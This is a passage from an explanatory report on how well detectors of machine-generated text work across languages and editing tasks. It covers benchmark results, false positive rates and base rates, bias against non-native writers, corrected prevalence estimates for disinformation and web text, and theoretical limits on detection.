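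Classifiers trained on the other five languages scored 0.969 on Slovak and 0.941 on Slovenian, although neither language was in any of the training sets. Language relatedness was a poor guide to choosing a training language. Croatian is closely related to Slovenian, but training on Croatian alone gave only 0.859 on Slovenian, while training on German gave 0.934. Someone without training data in the target language would do better to combine several other languages than to rely on its closest relative.

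BLUFF shows a similar effect on a larger scale. Without training in the test languages, mDeBERTa had an F1 of 87.2 on high-resource languages and 83.0 on low-resource ones. After joint training on all languages, it scored 84.1 and 89.5, reversing the gap. The paper's headline loss of 25.3 points concerns a different task, sorting true and false news into eight classes. Machine text is probably not inherently easier to detect in Yoruba than in English. The models may have written worse in low-resource languages, making their text easier to recognise, or the classifiers may have learned to tell the sources apart, because the human texts came from fact-checking organisations and the machine texts were based on news articles.

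In IndicDetect, XLM-RoBERTa-large reached an F1 of 94–98 after training in each language, when tested on texts like those it had trained on. On altered texts it still scored 96 in Telugu but only 61 in Hindi. Its AUROC on the altered Hindi texts was 99.4 out of 100, so it still ranked nearly every machine text above the human ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A new threshold would have recovered much of the loss, but in practice nobody knows which incoming texts have been altered.

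No statistical method did best in all three Indian languages. DetectLLM-LRR was the best of them in Hindi, with an average F1 of 77.8, but close to useless in Telugu, with 48.6. Devalla and colleagues limited the benchmark's human-written Tamil texts to those published before 2022, but they took the Telugu ones from current websites, so some of those may be machine-generated.

In these tests, training in the target language closes most of the gap and takes relatively little data. Devalla and colleagues used 500 training samples per setting, and Macko and Kopal used 3,944, numbers that a university or a large newsroom could collect. A trained classifier is the better first choice where such data exist, and a statistical detector with a scoring model that works well in that language is a reasonable fallback.

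### Text that a person wrote with a model's help

Most of these tests asked a model for a complete text on a given subject. Many people use models for smaller tasks, and detectors do much worse on the resulting text. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) based its test on surveys of how Wikipedia editors use models. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek, wrote the opening paragraph of a section from supplied material, continued a paragraph that a person had begun, summarised an article, and reworded a biased sentence neutrally. The table gives the average accuracy of XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa after training on each task and language, where guessing would give 50%.

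| Task | English | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | 86.8% | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| Continuing a human paragraph | 85.3% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Summary | 90.9% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Rewording one sentence | 64.0% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Accuracy depended far more on the kind of help than on the language. The low score on single sentences is partly due to their length, since accuracy in English rose to 79.7% for reworded paragraphs. The detectors that needed no such training did poorly, and no group of them averaged more than 65% on any task. *WETBench*, an earlier and smaller version of the benchmark (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), found averages of 78% for trained detectors and 58% for the rest.

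Ready-made detectors lost the most accuracy. Four of them were 92–98% accurate on English articles that GPT-4o had written from only a title, but 47–73% accurate on opening paragraphs, continuations and summaries, and about 55% accurate on reworded sentences. A vendor's accuracy figure for complete machine-written articles is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will perform on a platform where people edit with a model.

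Training a detector on harder texts helps it with easy ones, but the reverse is rarely true. An English mDeBERTa classifier trained on opening paragraphs and summaries was 90% accurate on articles, news and reviews that GPT-4o had written from simple instructions. One trained on simple Wikipedia articles classified all such articles correctly but scored 50.2% on the editing tasks, which is about chance. It had relied heavily on formatting, such as heading markers. The pattern was weaker in Vietnamese, where training on simple articles still gave 75.8%.

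Whether a missed text counts as an error depends on how it is labelled. Quaremba and colleagues label a reworded sentence as machine text even though much of its wording may still be the editor's. DetectRL-X has a separate three-class test that gives human text a model has polished, expanded or condensed its own class. On that test, mDeBERTa scored an F1 of 96.8 on familiar kinds of text, but 76.3 on unseen languages and about 66 on texts of 64 tokens. Binoculars scored only 44.1 even on familiar kinds. In a similar BLUFF test with four classes, including machine translation, mDeBERTa scored 59.9 on low-resource languages it had not trained on and 77.5 after joint training.

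With a threshold set for 1% false positives, Ozaman's two-class mDeBERTa flagged 82.5% of Kazakh passages that a model had continued from about 50 words written by a human. It flagged only 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished and 7.9% of machine translations from Russian. A teacher might be content with these rates, but an editor looking for translated propaganda would not be, since the detector would miss more than nine in ten of the translations.

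### A test for one language and one genre

A published score for the right language is a start, but a local test is safer because genre, length and threshold all change the result. Ozaman's Kazakh benchmark shows how to build such a test and where it can go wrong. Existing material is worth looking for before building a new test. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) offers another benchmark for Hindi, and Ozaman notes that the research contest *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025) included 2,471 Kazakh test texts.

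The first step is to decide which kinds of mixed text the detector should flag. The next is to collect human text in the language and genre. It should be recent, since subjects and style change, but anything published after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 may be machine-generated. The practical solution is to use mostly older text and add new text only from writers whose drafts or editing history someone can check. Ozaman took 3,811 passages from Wikipedia, news sites, other web pages and published student essays, all of which demonstrably existed before ChatGPT's release. Someone who knows the language also has to read a sample, because older text can still be unusable. A native speaker who checked 52 random passages from Ozaman accepted only 33. Most of the others were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation.

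The next step is to generate machine text on the same subjects and at the same lengths, using the models that people are likely to use now along with models built for the language. The text should also cover the editing tasks that matter locally. Ozaman's mDeBERTa caught at least 96.8% of passages from every global model in the test, but only 47.1% from KazLLM and 62.7% from Sherkala, two small models adapted to Kazakh. Binoculars caught 44% of the passages from these two that mDeBERTa had missed, so adding a second detector of the other kind can help. However, in a later version that combined the two detectors at a joint limit of 1% false positives, the share of text caught from familiar models fell from 98.7% to 85.2%.

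As in tests with human readers, the human and machine texts need the same formatting. It also helps to check how well crude features alone can separate them. In Ozaman's data, a simple formula based on 23 surface statistics, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths, reached an AUROC of 0.979. The human passages came from the middle of published pages, while the machine passages were complete compositions, and 86% of the human test passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of the machine ones. A classifier's excellent score on such data partly reflects these differences and will probably be lower on real submissions.

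The threshold should be set on human texts that were not used in training. At the default threshold of 0.5, mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of human test passages. Ozaman then set the threshold so that mDeBERTa flagged 1% of 391 separate human passages. On the test set, it then flagged 0.8% of human passages and still caught 98.8% of the text from familiar models. But 1% of 391 is only about four passages, so the true false positive rate at such a threshold could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. Even a detector that flags none of 300 human texts could have a true false positive rate of about 1%. The chance that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on how common machine text is among the texts being checked.

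A detector should be tested separately at each text length. When Ozaman cut the human passages to their first 50 words, the share that mDeBERTa flagged at the default threshold rose from 7.6% to 24.4%. The machine texts in the training set were shorter than the human ones, so the classifier had partly learned to treat short texts as machine-written. Adding the short outputs of KazLLM and Sherkala to the training set raised that share to 82.2%. A version with better-matched training lengths and a separate threshold for short texts flagged 1.3% of the 50-word human excerpts and 67.3% of the machine ones. A platform that checks comments should quote these last figures rather than those for full articles.

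If people write the language in more than one script, the detector should be tested on each script. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet, and mDeBERTa caught none of the machine passages after software had converted them to Latin letters. Converting them back before scoring raised the share caught to 99%. Ozaman used automatic conversion throughout, so text that people type in Latin letters might give a different result.

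Finally, testers should set some texts aside until they have made all their choices. Ozaman chose the released detector after seeing test results, and therefore considers the 1.5% false positive rate on other data less biased than the 0.9% rate on the test set.

The test needs repeating when models change, because newer models can be harder to detect. Macko and Kopal cite work on Czech and Slovak in which detectors missed more text from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5. None of the benchmarks includes a leading model of late 2026. MultiSocial and CEAID include GPT-3.5 Turbo, the generators in DetectRL-X and TSM-Bench date from 2023 to 2025, and IndicDetect includes DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025. Ozaman's benchmark is the most current, with models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8, but these are light or open versions. A new model requires only a new batch of machine text, perhaps a few hundred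 pieces, because the human texts and the false positive rate stay the same. A new genre, or a new version of the detector, means redoing the test on both human and machine text.

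## Reading a detector's result: error rates, base rates and prevalence estimates

A detector with known error rates can help people decide about a single text or estimate how much of a large collection a model wrote. Errors are less of a problem for the estimate, because an analyst who knows how often the detector flags human text by mistake can subtract the expected number of mistakes from the total without knowing which flags were wrong. A moderator deciding about a single post can't make that correction.

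### How often a flag is right

Let T be the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and π the base rate. Machine texts that the detector flags make up πT of all texts, and human texts that it wrongly flags make up (1 − π)F. Precision is therefore

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

People tend to ignore the base rate when they reason in percentages. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) mentions using whole numbers as a known remedy. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 posts, and a model wrote 2,000 of them.

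| | T = 0.69, F = 0.048 | T = 0.52, F = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine posts flagged | 1,380 | 1,040 |
| Machine posts missed | 620 | 960 |
| Human posts flagged | 4,704 | 245 |
| All flags | 6,084 | 1,285 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 81% |

Both pairs of error rates come from the same detection system, which Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested on several benchmarks in *Beyond Speculation*. The columns differ only in the test texts. A platform that doesn't know which benchmark its own posts resemble can't tell whether a flag is probably right or probably wrong.

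A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-generated by T/F. At a base rate of 2%, those odds start at 1 to 49, so a flag is more likely right than wrong only if T/F is above 49. That ratio is about 14 in the first column and 208 in the second. When machine text is rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than catching more machine text does. Even if the system in the first column caught every machine post, its precision would rise only to 30%.

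The base rate should describe the texts that people actually check. If moderators run the detector only on accounts that already look suspicious, and a model wrote 30% of those accounts' posts, the error rates in the first column give a precision of 86%.

Some current detectors make far fewer mistakes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as machine-written. On a non-English benchmark, it caught 70.8% of machine texts. At these rates, it would flag about 1,416 machine posts and 10 human ones in the example, a precision of about 99%. That figure is probably too optimistic for social media, whose posts are often shorter, because the web pages all had at least 500 characters. Developers also often train detectors on old web pages, so the detectors may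 make more errors on new human writing.

### What the number on the screen means

Many detectors show a percentage instead of a flag. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, the share of sentences that look machine-written, a rescaled score or a rank in some reference collection. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for people who verify news. The tool sorts sentences into four classes, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated", and displays a percentage of the full text on a gauge. A journalist could easily mistake 80% on that gauge for an 80% chance that a machine wrote the article.

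Even when a detector's score is a true probability, it depends on a base rate, usually the share of machine-generated texts in the set the developer used to calibrate the detector. If that share was half, the probability will be too high for a newsroom that receives little machine-generated text.

A detector's error rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate was about ten times as high when "mixed" labels and less confident results also counted as flags. An editor who acts on "mixed" labels therefore can't rely on an error rate that covers only the "AI" label.

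### Whose writing detectors flag by mistake

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 human-written essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written.

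Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, like machine text. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 57%. But the samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in age and task, so the gap may not be entirely due to native language.

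Later tests had mixed results. According to Schnell, a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. It found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Turnitin reported a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

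In the closest follow-up, *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on Liang and colleagues' essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the bias in English had become smaller but was still serious. In Czech, they found no consistent bias in any of three detectors. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native writers and 1 of 100 by native ones. The non-native Czech was, on average, harder for a language model to predict, probably because Czech has many word endings to get wrong and errors make a text less predictable. A detector could still be inaccurate even if it treated both groups similarly. One that Al Ali and colleagues trained themselves flagged 33% of the non-native essays and 38% of the native ones.

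*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) found that English proficiency affected the accuracy of all ten detectors tested, but detectors were not always less accurate for learners. Binoculars was 94–95% accurate for learners at every level and 90% accurate for native speakers. These figures combine human essays with machine essays that imitated the same groups, so they don't show which group would face more false accusations.

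Human editing can also change a detector's result. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple statistical score. The highest rates partly reflect a threshold that doesn't suit those scores. After human editing, the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company. The study shows that detectors react to style, but it doesn't measure bias against non-native writers because it included no native writers for comparison.

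Other groups have received less attention. Chambers and Kelley found that an OpenAI detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums on autism and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is statistically significant but small, and people who post in autism forums may not be autistic. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. The survey doesn't show how many of these accusations began with a detector's result.

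The evidence does not show that detectors in general are biased against non-native writers, or that they no longer are. Anyone who plans to act on flags should measure F separately for the groups that errors would affect. If F is 23% for non-native writers, as in the English test of Plagramme, T is 69% and the base rate is 2%, only about 6% of the flags on their texts are correct.

### What a flag justifies

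A flag is a reason to examine a text more closely, but it is not enough to justify a penalty or a public accusation. Schnell separates four claims that people often confuse: the text resembles machine text, a model produced it, a particular person used the model, and doing so broke a rule. A detector provides evidence for the first claim and perhaps the second. The third requires evidence about the person, and the fourth depends on the rule, which may allow translation or grammar correction. A flag also does not show that anything in the text is false.

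The response to flagged posts should also depend on the detector's likely precision. With the error rates in the first column of the example, a platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 4,704 human posts along with 1,380 machine ones. Sending the same posts to a human reviewer would take time, but no post would be removed because of the flag alone.

Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote. The organisers had a reason to look into the story, but a public review can damage an author's reputation whatever the outcome, so it is better to make the first enquiries privately where possible.

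For a known author, a closer look can include earlier drafts, notes and a conversation about how the text came about. Schnell adds that this evidence is imperfect too, since people can fake drafts and some explain their work badly under pressure. For anonymous accounts, the signs that exposed earlier influence campaigns, such as copied sentences and invented authors, are more useful than rereading the text for style.

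A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. On 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and an open version of Pangram flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If two detectors each flag 69% of machine texts and 4.8% of human texts, and their results are independent for both kinds of text, a flag from one is right 23% of the time at a base rate of 2%. A flag from both is right 81% of the time, but requiring both flags would catch only 48% of the machine texts.

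Detectors that rely on the same property of a text tend to make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been three at most. Agreement among similar detectors is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote a text. Similarly, if a detector is reacting to a writer's style, ten flagged posts by that writer may not be much better evidence than one.

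### Machine text among fact-checked posts

Macko and colleagues used their system to estimate how much machine text appears in disinformation. Their main collection, MultiClaim, contains social media posts in many languages that match claims examined by professional fact-checkers. It has about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023. The system combines two detectors, both based on Google's Gemma 2 but trained on different texts. It flags a post if one detector gives it the maximum score of 1.0 and the other scores it above 0.

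One of the two detectors had a false positive rate of over 10% on benchmark texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian. For these languages, the researchers ignored its maximum scores, so only the other detector could trigger a flag. This prevents many false alarms but presumably also leaves more machine text undetected, so flagged shares in these four languages are not comparable with those in others.

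The system flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from 2024, though the 2024 data end in March. Over all years, the flagged share was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%). The share was 0.64% on Twitter, 1.29% on Facebook and 1.5% on Instagram.

There is little sign that false posts were more often machine-generated than true ones. The flagged share was 1.36% among posts with the verdict "false" and 0.76% among those with the verdict "true", but the second figure represents only six of 786 posts. Macko and colleagues conclude that their results don't indicate significantly more use of models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

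The system's precision was at least about 93% in every benchmark test. Macko and colleagues assume the same minimum for MultiClaim and conclude that models generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts (1.85% × 0.93). But the benchmark with the lowest precision was half machine text, probably a far higher share than in MultiClaim. The last column of the table recalculates precision for a base rate of 2%.

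| Benchmark | Machine share | T | F | Published precision | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULTITuDE (news) | 89% | 0.744 | 0.009 | 99.9% | 62% |
| MultiSocial (social media) | 87% | 0.499 | 0.011 | 99.7% | 49% |
| SemEval (essays and news) | 52% | 0.985 | 0.058 | 94.9% | 26% |
| GenAI (various) | 51% | 0.519 | 0.003 | 99.6% | 81% |
| MIX (various) | 50% | 0.692 | 0.048 | 93.6% | 23% |

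The three lowest false positive rates come from MULTITuDE, MultiSocial and GenAI, and the researchers trained the detectors on the training portions of these same datasets. The detectors may do worse on unfamiliar texts. Among the MultiClaim posts, however, F must be well below 5%, because the system flagged only 0.93% of all posts in 2021.

### Subtracting the false positives

The 2021 posts make a better correction possible. The flagged share q of a collection consists of correct and false flags:

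q = πT + (1 − π)F

Solving for the share of machine text gives

π = (q − F) / (T − F)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Macko and colleagues suggest that flags from earlier years can serve as a baseline, but don't carry out the correction. The following estimates apply the formula to their published figures.

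If every flag in 2021 was a mistake, then F = 0.0093. If T also lies between 0.50 (the value for social media posts) and 0.74 (the value for news), the formula gives (0.0185 − 0.0093) / (0.50 − 0.0093) = 1.9% for 2023 at the lower value of T and 1.3% at the higher one. For early 2024 it gives 1.7% to 2.5%. On these assumptions, about half of the flags in 2023 were wrong. The published 1.7% is a reasonable estimate, though not a minimum. It lies within the corrected range because it counts too many flags as correct but leaves out the machine posts that the system missed, and these two errors roughly cancel out.

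Chance alone can't explain the rise. With about 25,000 posts a year, the difference of 0.92 points between 2021 and 2023 has a margin of error of about 0.2 points if the posts are independent, which widens the range for 2023 to about 1.0–2.3%. The assumptions matter more:

| Assumption | Estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 2021 flags were wrong, T = 0.74 | 1.3% |
| All 2021 flags were wrong, T = 0.50 | 1.9% |
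| All 2021 flags were wrong, T = 0.25 | 3.8% |
| Half of the 2021 flags were right, T = 0.50 | 2.8% |
| F rose by half between 2021 and 2023, T = 0.50 | 0.9% |

A T of 0.25 is possible if the models behind the 2023 posts were harder to detect than those in the benchmarks. Some of the 2021 flags may also have been correct, since machine translation was already common. F may have risen if the mix of languages or subjects changed. None of these estimates distinguishes text that a model invented from a person's post that a model polished. They also apply only to posts that fact-checkers chose to examine, which are not a random sample of disinformation.

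Macko and colleagues also averaged the two detectors' raw scores by year, and estimated from the increase that at least 1.5% to 15% of the 2023 posts were machine-generated. This estimate deserves little weight because the raw scores are not reliable probabilities. The averages for 2021 were 0.04 and 0.27, and the second would mean that over a quarter of that year's posts were machine-generated, before ChatGPT existed.

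The high shares in Polish and French also need a baseline, but the paper gives none for individual languages. In a separate collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the system flagged over 10% of the French texts and about 4.7% of the English ones. Models may have written a larger share of the French posts, or the system may wrongly flag human-written French more often. Running the system on French posts from before ChatGPT would help distinguish between these explanations.

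A change over a short period is easier to interpret than a difference between languages. In a sample of tweets about the 2024 US election, the share that the detector flagged rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in early November. False positives alone could explain the January figure, but they could explain the rise only if human tweets had changed considerably in those ten months.

### The same correction for the web

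Visokay and colleagues built this kind of correction into a statistical model of the public web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, used the 30 crawls from before 2022 to measure false positives, and let error rates vary with language, length and type of website. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. At that base rate, even a detector with T = 0.69 and F = 0.048 would have a precision of 82%, so the 2% in the first example is far too low for an average web page today.

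Their data also show that a detector's false positive rate can be much higher on web pages than on a benchmark. They set the open Pangram model's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages (English and another language). The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Without correction, these results would imply that more than a quarter of the bilingual pages were machine-written before ChatGPT existed. After correction against these old pages, the estimate for bilingual pages in August 2026 is only 20.2%.

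The estimated share of machine text is 32.8% for pages in English only and 17.0% for pages without any English, with a published interval of 15.4–18.4% for the latter. That interval is probably too narrow, because it depends on a true positive rate of 36.3% from a single benchmark with machine text from models of about 2023. The benchmark contains no French, Spanish or Japanese, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the validation texts cover. If the detector caught only about 19% of machine text on the non-English pages, and false positives were negligible, their share would be as high as the English one. If it caught more than 36.3%, the gap would be wider than the published figures show.

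An analyst can apply the same method to a smaller collection, such as the comments on a Slovak news site. As in a local test, the site's comments from before ChatGPT give F and newly generated comments give T, with the same detector threshold throughout. The estimate becomes unstable when T is only slightly larger than F, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. It can be negative if the detector flags fewer recent comments than old ones. The analyst can then report that the detector found no measurable increase, but not that the site is free of machine text.

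## How far better generation can weaken detection

A detector's true positive rate depends on the models whose text it checks, and those models keep improving. If machine text became statistically identical to human text, no detector could do better than guessing. Researchers can calculate how much detection is possible at a given distance from that point, but they have to measure how close current models are to it.

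### The limit for a single text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, treat human writing as one probability distribution over all possible texts, H, and a model's output as another, M. The total variation distance (TV) between them is

TV = max<sub>E</sub> |P<sub>M</sub>(E) − P<sub>H</sub>(E)|

where E can be any set of texts. It is the largest gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that have some property. If 30% of machine articles and 10% of human ones end with a summary, TV is at least 0.2. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

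The texts that a detector flags are also such a set, so its true positive rate T can exceed its false positive rate F by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, even a perfect detector catches at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging the highest possible T over all values of F from 0 to 1 gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, that is 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89. Schnell gives the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts are machine-generated, the best possible detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of all texts, or 40% at a TV of 0.2.

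The theorem holds for any detector, but people can dispute the premise that better models bring TV towards zero. Sadasivan and colleagues say this premise is hard to analyse precisely and offer two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned artificial sequences of three tokens, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, the estimated TV between web text and GPT-2's output fell as the model grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which discards most of what a detector could use. GPT-2 is also a base model, so neither experiment tests the effect of post-training.

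Working detectors provide better evidence of the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, because TV is at least as large as any detector's true positive rate (T) minus its false positive rate (F). In Ozaman's Kazakh benchmark, mDeBERTa caught 98.8% of the text from familiar models and flagged 0.8% of the human passages. TV between those two collections was therefore about 0.98 or more, although part of that difference came from how the passages were selected.

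The leading 2026 models from at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were evidently still well short of matching human writing, though the evidence is indirect. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from the three developers' models. If each developer supplied a third of the texts, the total variation distance (TV) between any two developers' texts was at least 0.94. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so human text on the same tasks can be within 0.47 of at most one developer's texts.

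### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, object that an investigator often has more than one text, for example all the posts of a Twitter account. Let δ be the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text for a single post. By definition, some property occurs in a share p of human posts and a share p + δ of machine posts. The investigator collects n independent posts from one source and decides "machine" if the share with the property is above p + δ/2, halfway between the two.

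Chernoff's bound limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it shows that a human collection ends up above the halfway mark with a probability of at most exp(−nδ²/2), and the same limit applies to a machine collection ending up below it. T is then at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2) and F is at most exp(−nδ²/2). Subtracting one from the other gives a minimum for the distance between the two kinds of collection:

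TV<sub>n</sub> ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.2 and 150 posts, the exponent is −3 and TV<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.90. If 10% of human posts and 30% of machine posts have the property, a human account has about 15 such posts and a machine account about 45. A cut-off at 30 misclassifies at most 5% of either kind of account. With fewer than 35 posts, the formula gives no guarantee. Halving δ to 0.1 raises the number of posts needed for the same bound from 150 to 600.

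Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues with older models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, support the general idea. Detectors did better on longer texts, even after paraphrasing had reduced their performance by about 15%. The AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. This rise is suspiciously large, because a second independent text should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81 if scores follow normal distributions of equal width. Perhaps the same texts appeared in several pairs, which would have made the task easier.

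Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. A teacher with a single essay faces the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, while a platform with an account's full history may overcome it by combining posts.

### When more posts do not help

Posts in a campaign are rarely independent. If 150 posts reword the same ten messages, they may contain little more evidence than ten posts, which is too few for any guarantee. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of c related texts, where ρ measures the strength of dependence from 0 to 1. They conclude that detection remains possible for any δ above zero, but the inequality used in their proof applies only if ρ(1 − 1/c) is smaller than δ/2. With δ = 0.2 and groups of 15 posts, it stops applying once ρ exceeds about 0.11, and adding more groups of the same kind doesn't help. Detection may still work then, but the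 theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The investigator also has to know that the posts share a source. This is usually a fair assumption for a single account. For a network of 150 accounts, the investigation has to establish it, and account records or copied sentences may have exposed the campaign before anyone needs a detector. If the investigator groups posts wrongly and ordinary users wrote half of them, the distance per post falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the same guarantee takes 600 posts. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single text. It treats some sentences of a machine text as if they came from the human distribution, and finds that detection gets harder as their share grows.

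The assumption of a single human distribution is the least realistic. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write differently, and Schnell argues that no standard distribution of human prose exists. Suppose the property in the example appears in 10% of human posts overall but in 25% of posts by people writing in a second language. About 37 of every 150 posts by such a person would have the property, and the test would label the account a machine about nine times in ten. Collecting more posts would make this mistake more likely. A platform would therefore need a separate value of p for each language and, ideally, for different groups of writers.

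*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows that if a share s of students write within a distance d of machine text, a detector that catches a share T of machine essays has an average false positive rate of at least s(T − d). With s = 10%, d = 0.05 and T = 80%, the rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. If a university allows no student a false positive rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to machine text is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. This limit comes from the diversity of writers, so it would remain even if models stopped improving.

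The inequality is correct, but nobody has measured s or d. Garland chose the values to reproduce error rates from published tests, and those errors may come from poor detectors rather than real overlap. The commercial detector Pangram flagged almost none of the old web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested it on, which suggests much less overlap on the web. If it also detected about 71% of machine pages, as it did on a separate benchmark, well under 0.1% of the human pages could come from writers within 0.05 of machine text. Short essays by language learners may overlap more, because the task leaves less room for variation.

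### What current detectors pick up

These limits apply to an ideal detector. Real detectors use whatever separated human from machine text in their training data, and recent work suggests that much of this is the style that post-training adds. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, such as those of Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions continued the same openings of human texts in five genres, and the researchers kept only continuations of similar length to the human ones. They then measured the length of the word sequences that each text shared with a large collection of writing from before 2023. In every genre, the human texts shared the longest sequences, followed by those from the base models and then those from the post-trained models.

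Most detectors flagged text from post-trained models more often than text from base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found that commercial detectors often judge base-model text to be human.

Base-model text may still be statistically far from human text. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* was trained on data that included base-model text, and its 97.33% accuracy on such text implies a TV of about 0.95 or more, though the test was small. Commercial detectors may have been trained on too little of it.

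Post-training can reduce the em dashes and heavy formatting that many people regard as signs of a chatbot. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes and 28 formatting features across ten essays before post-training, and no em dashes and five formatting features after it. Ten essays from one small model are not much evidence, but they are enough to show that the signs differ between models.

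Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, looked for a more general signal. They trained a separate detector for every combination of seven models (including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B), four English genres and six ways of prompting. These detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data and much worse on other text. The researchers then checked whether changes in 80 linguistic features, such as the use of pronouns or the passive, explained the losses. Some features correlated strongly with accuracy in particular settings, but none did in all of them. With 80 features, about four should pass the usual significance test by chance, so the weaker correlations mean little.

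A detector seems to learn the differences between the particular human and machine texts it was trained on, rather than a general mark of machine writing. That would explain why detectors lose accuracy on new genres and altered text in benchmarks. It also means a detector can fail on a new model's text even if that text is no more human-like than the previous model's.

### Rewriting does not always hide machine text

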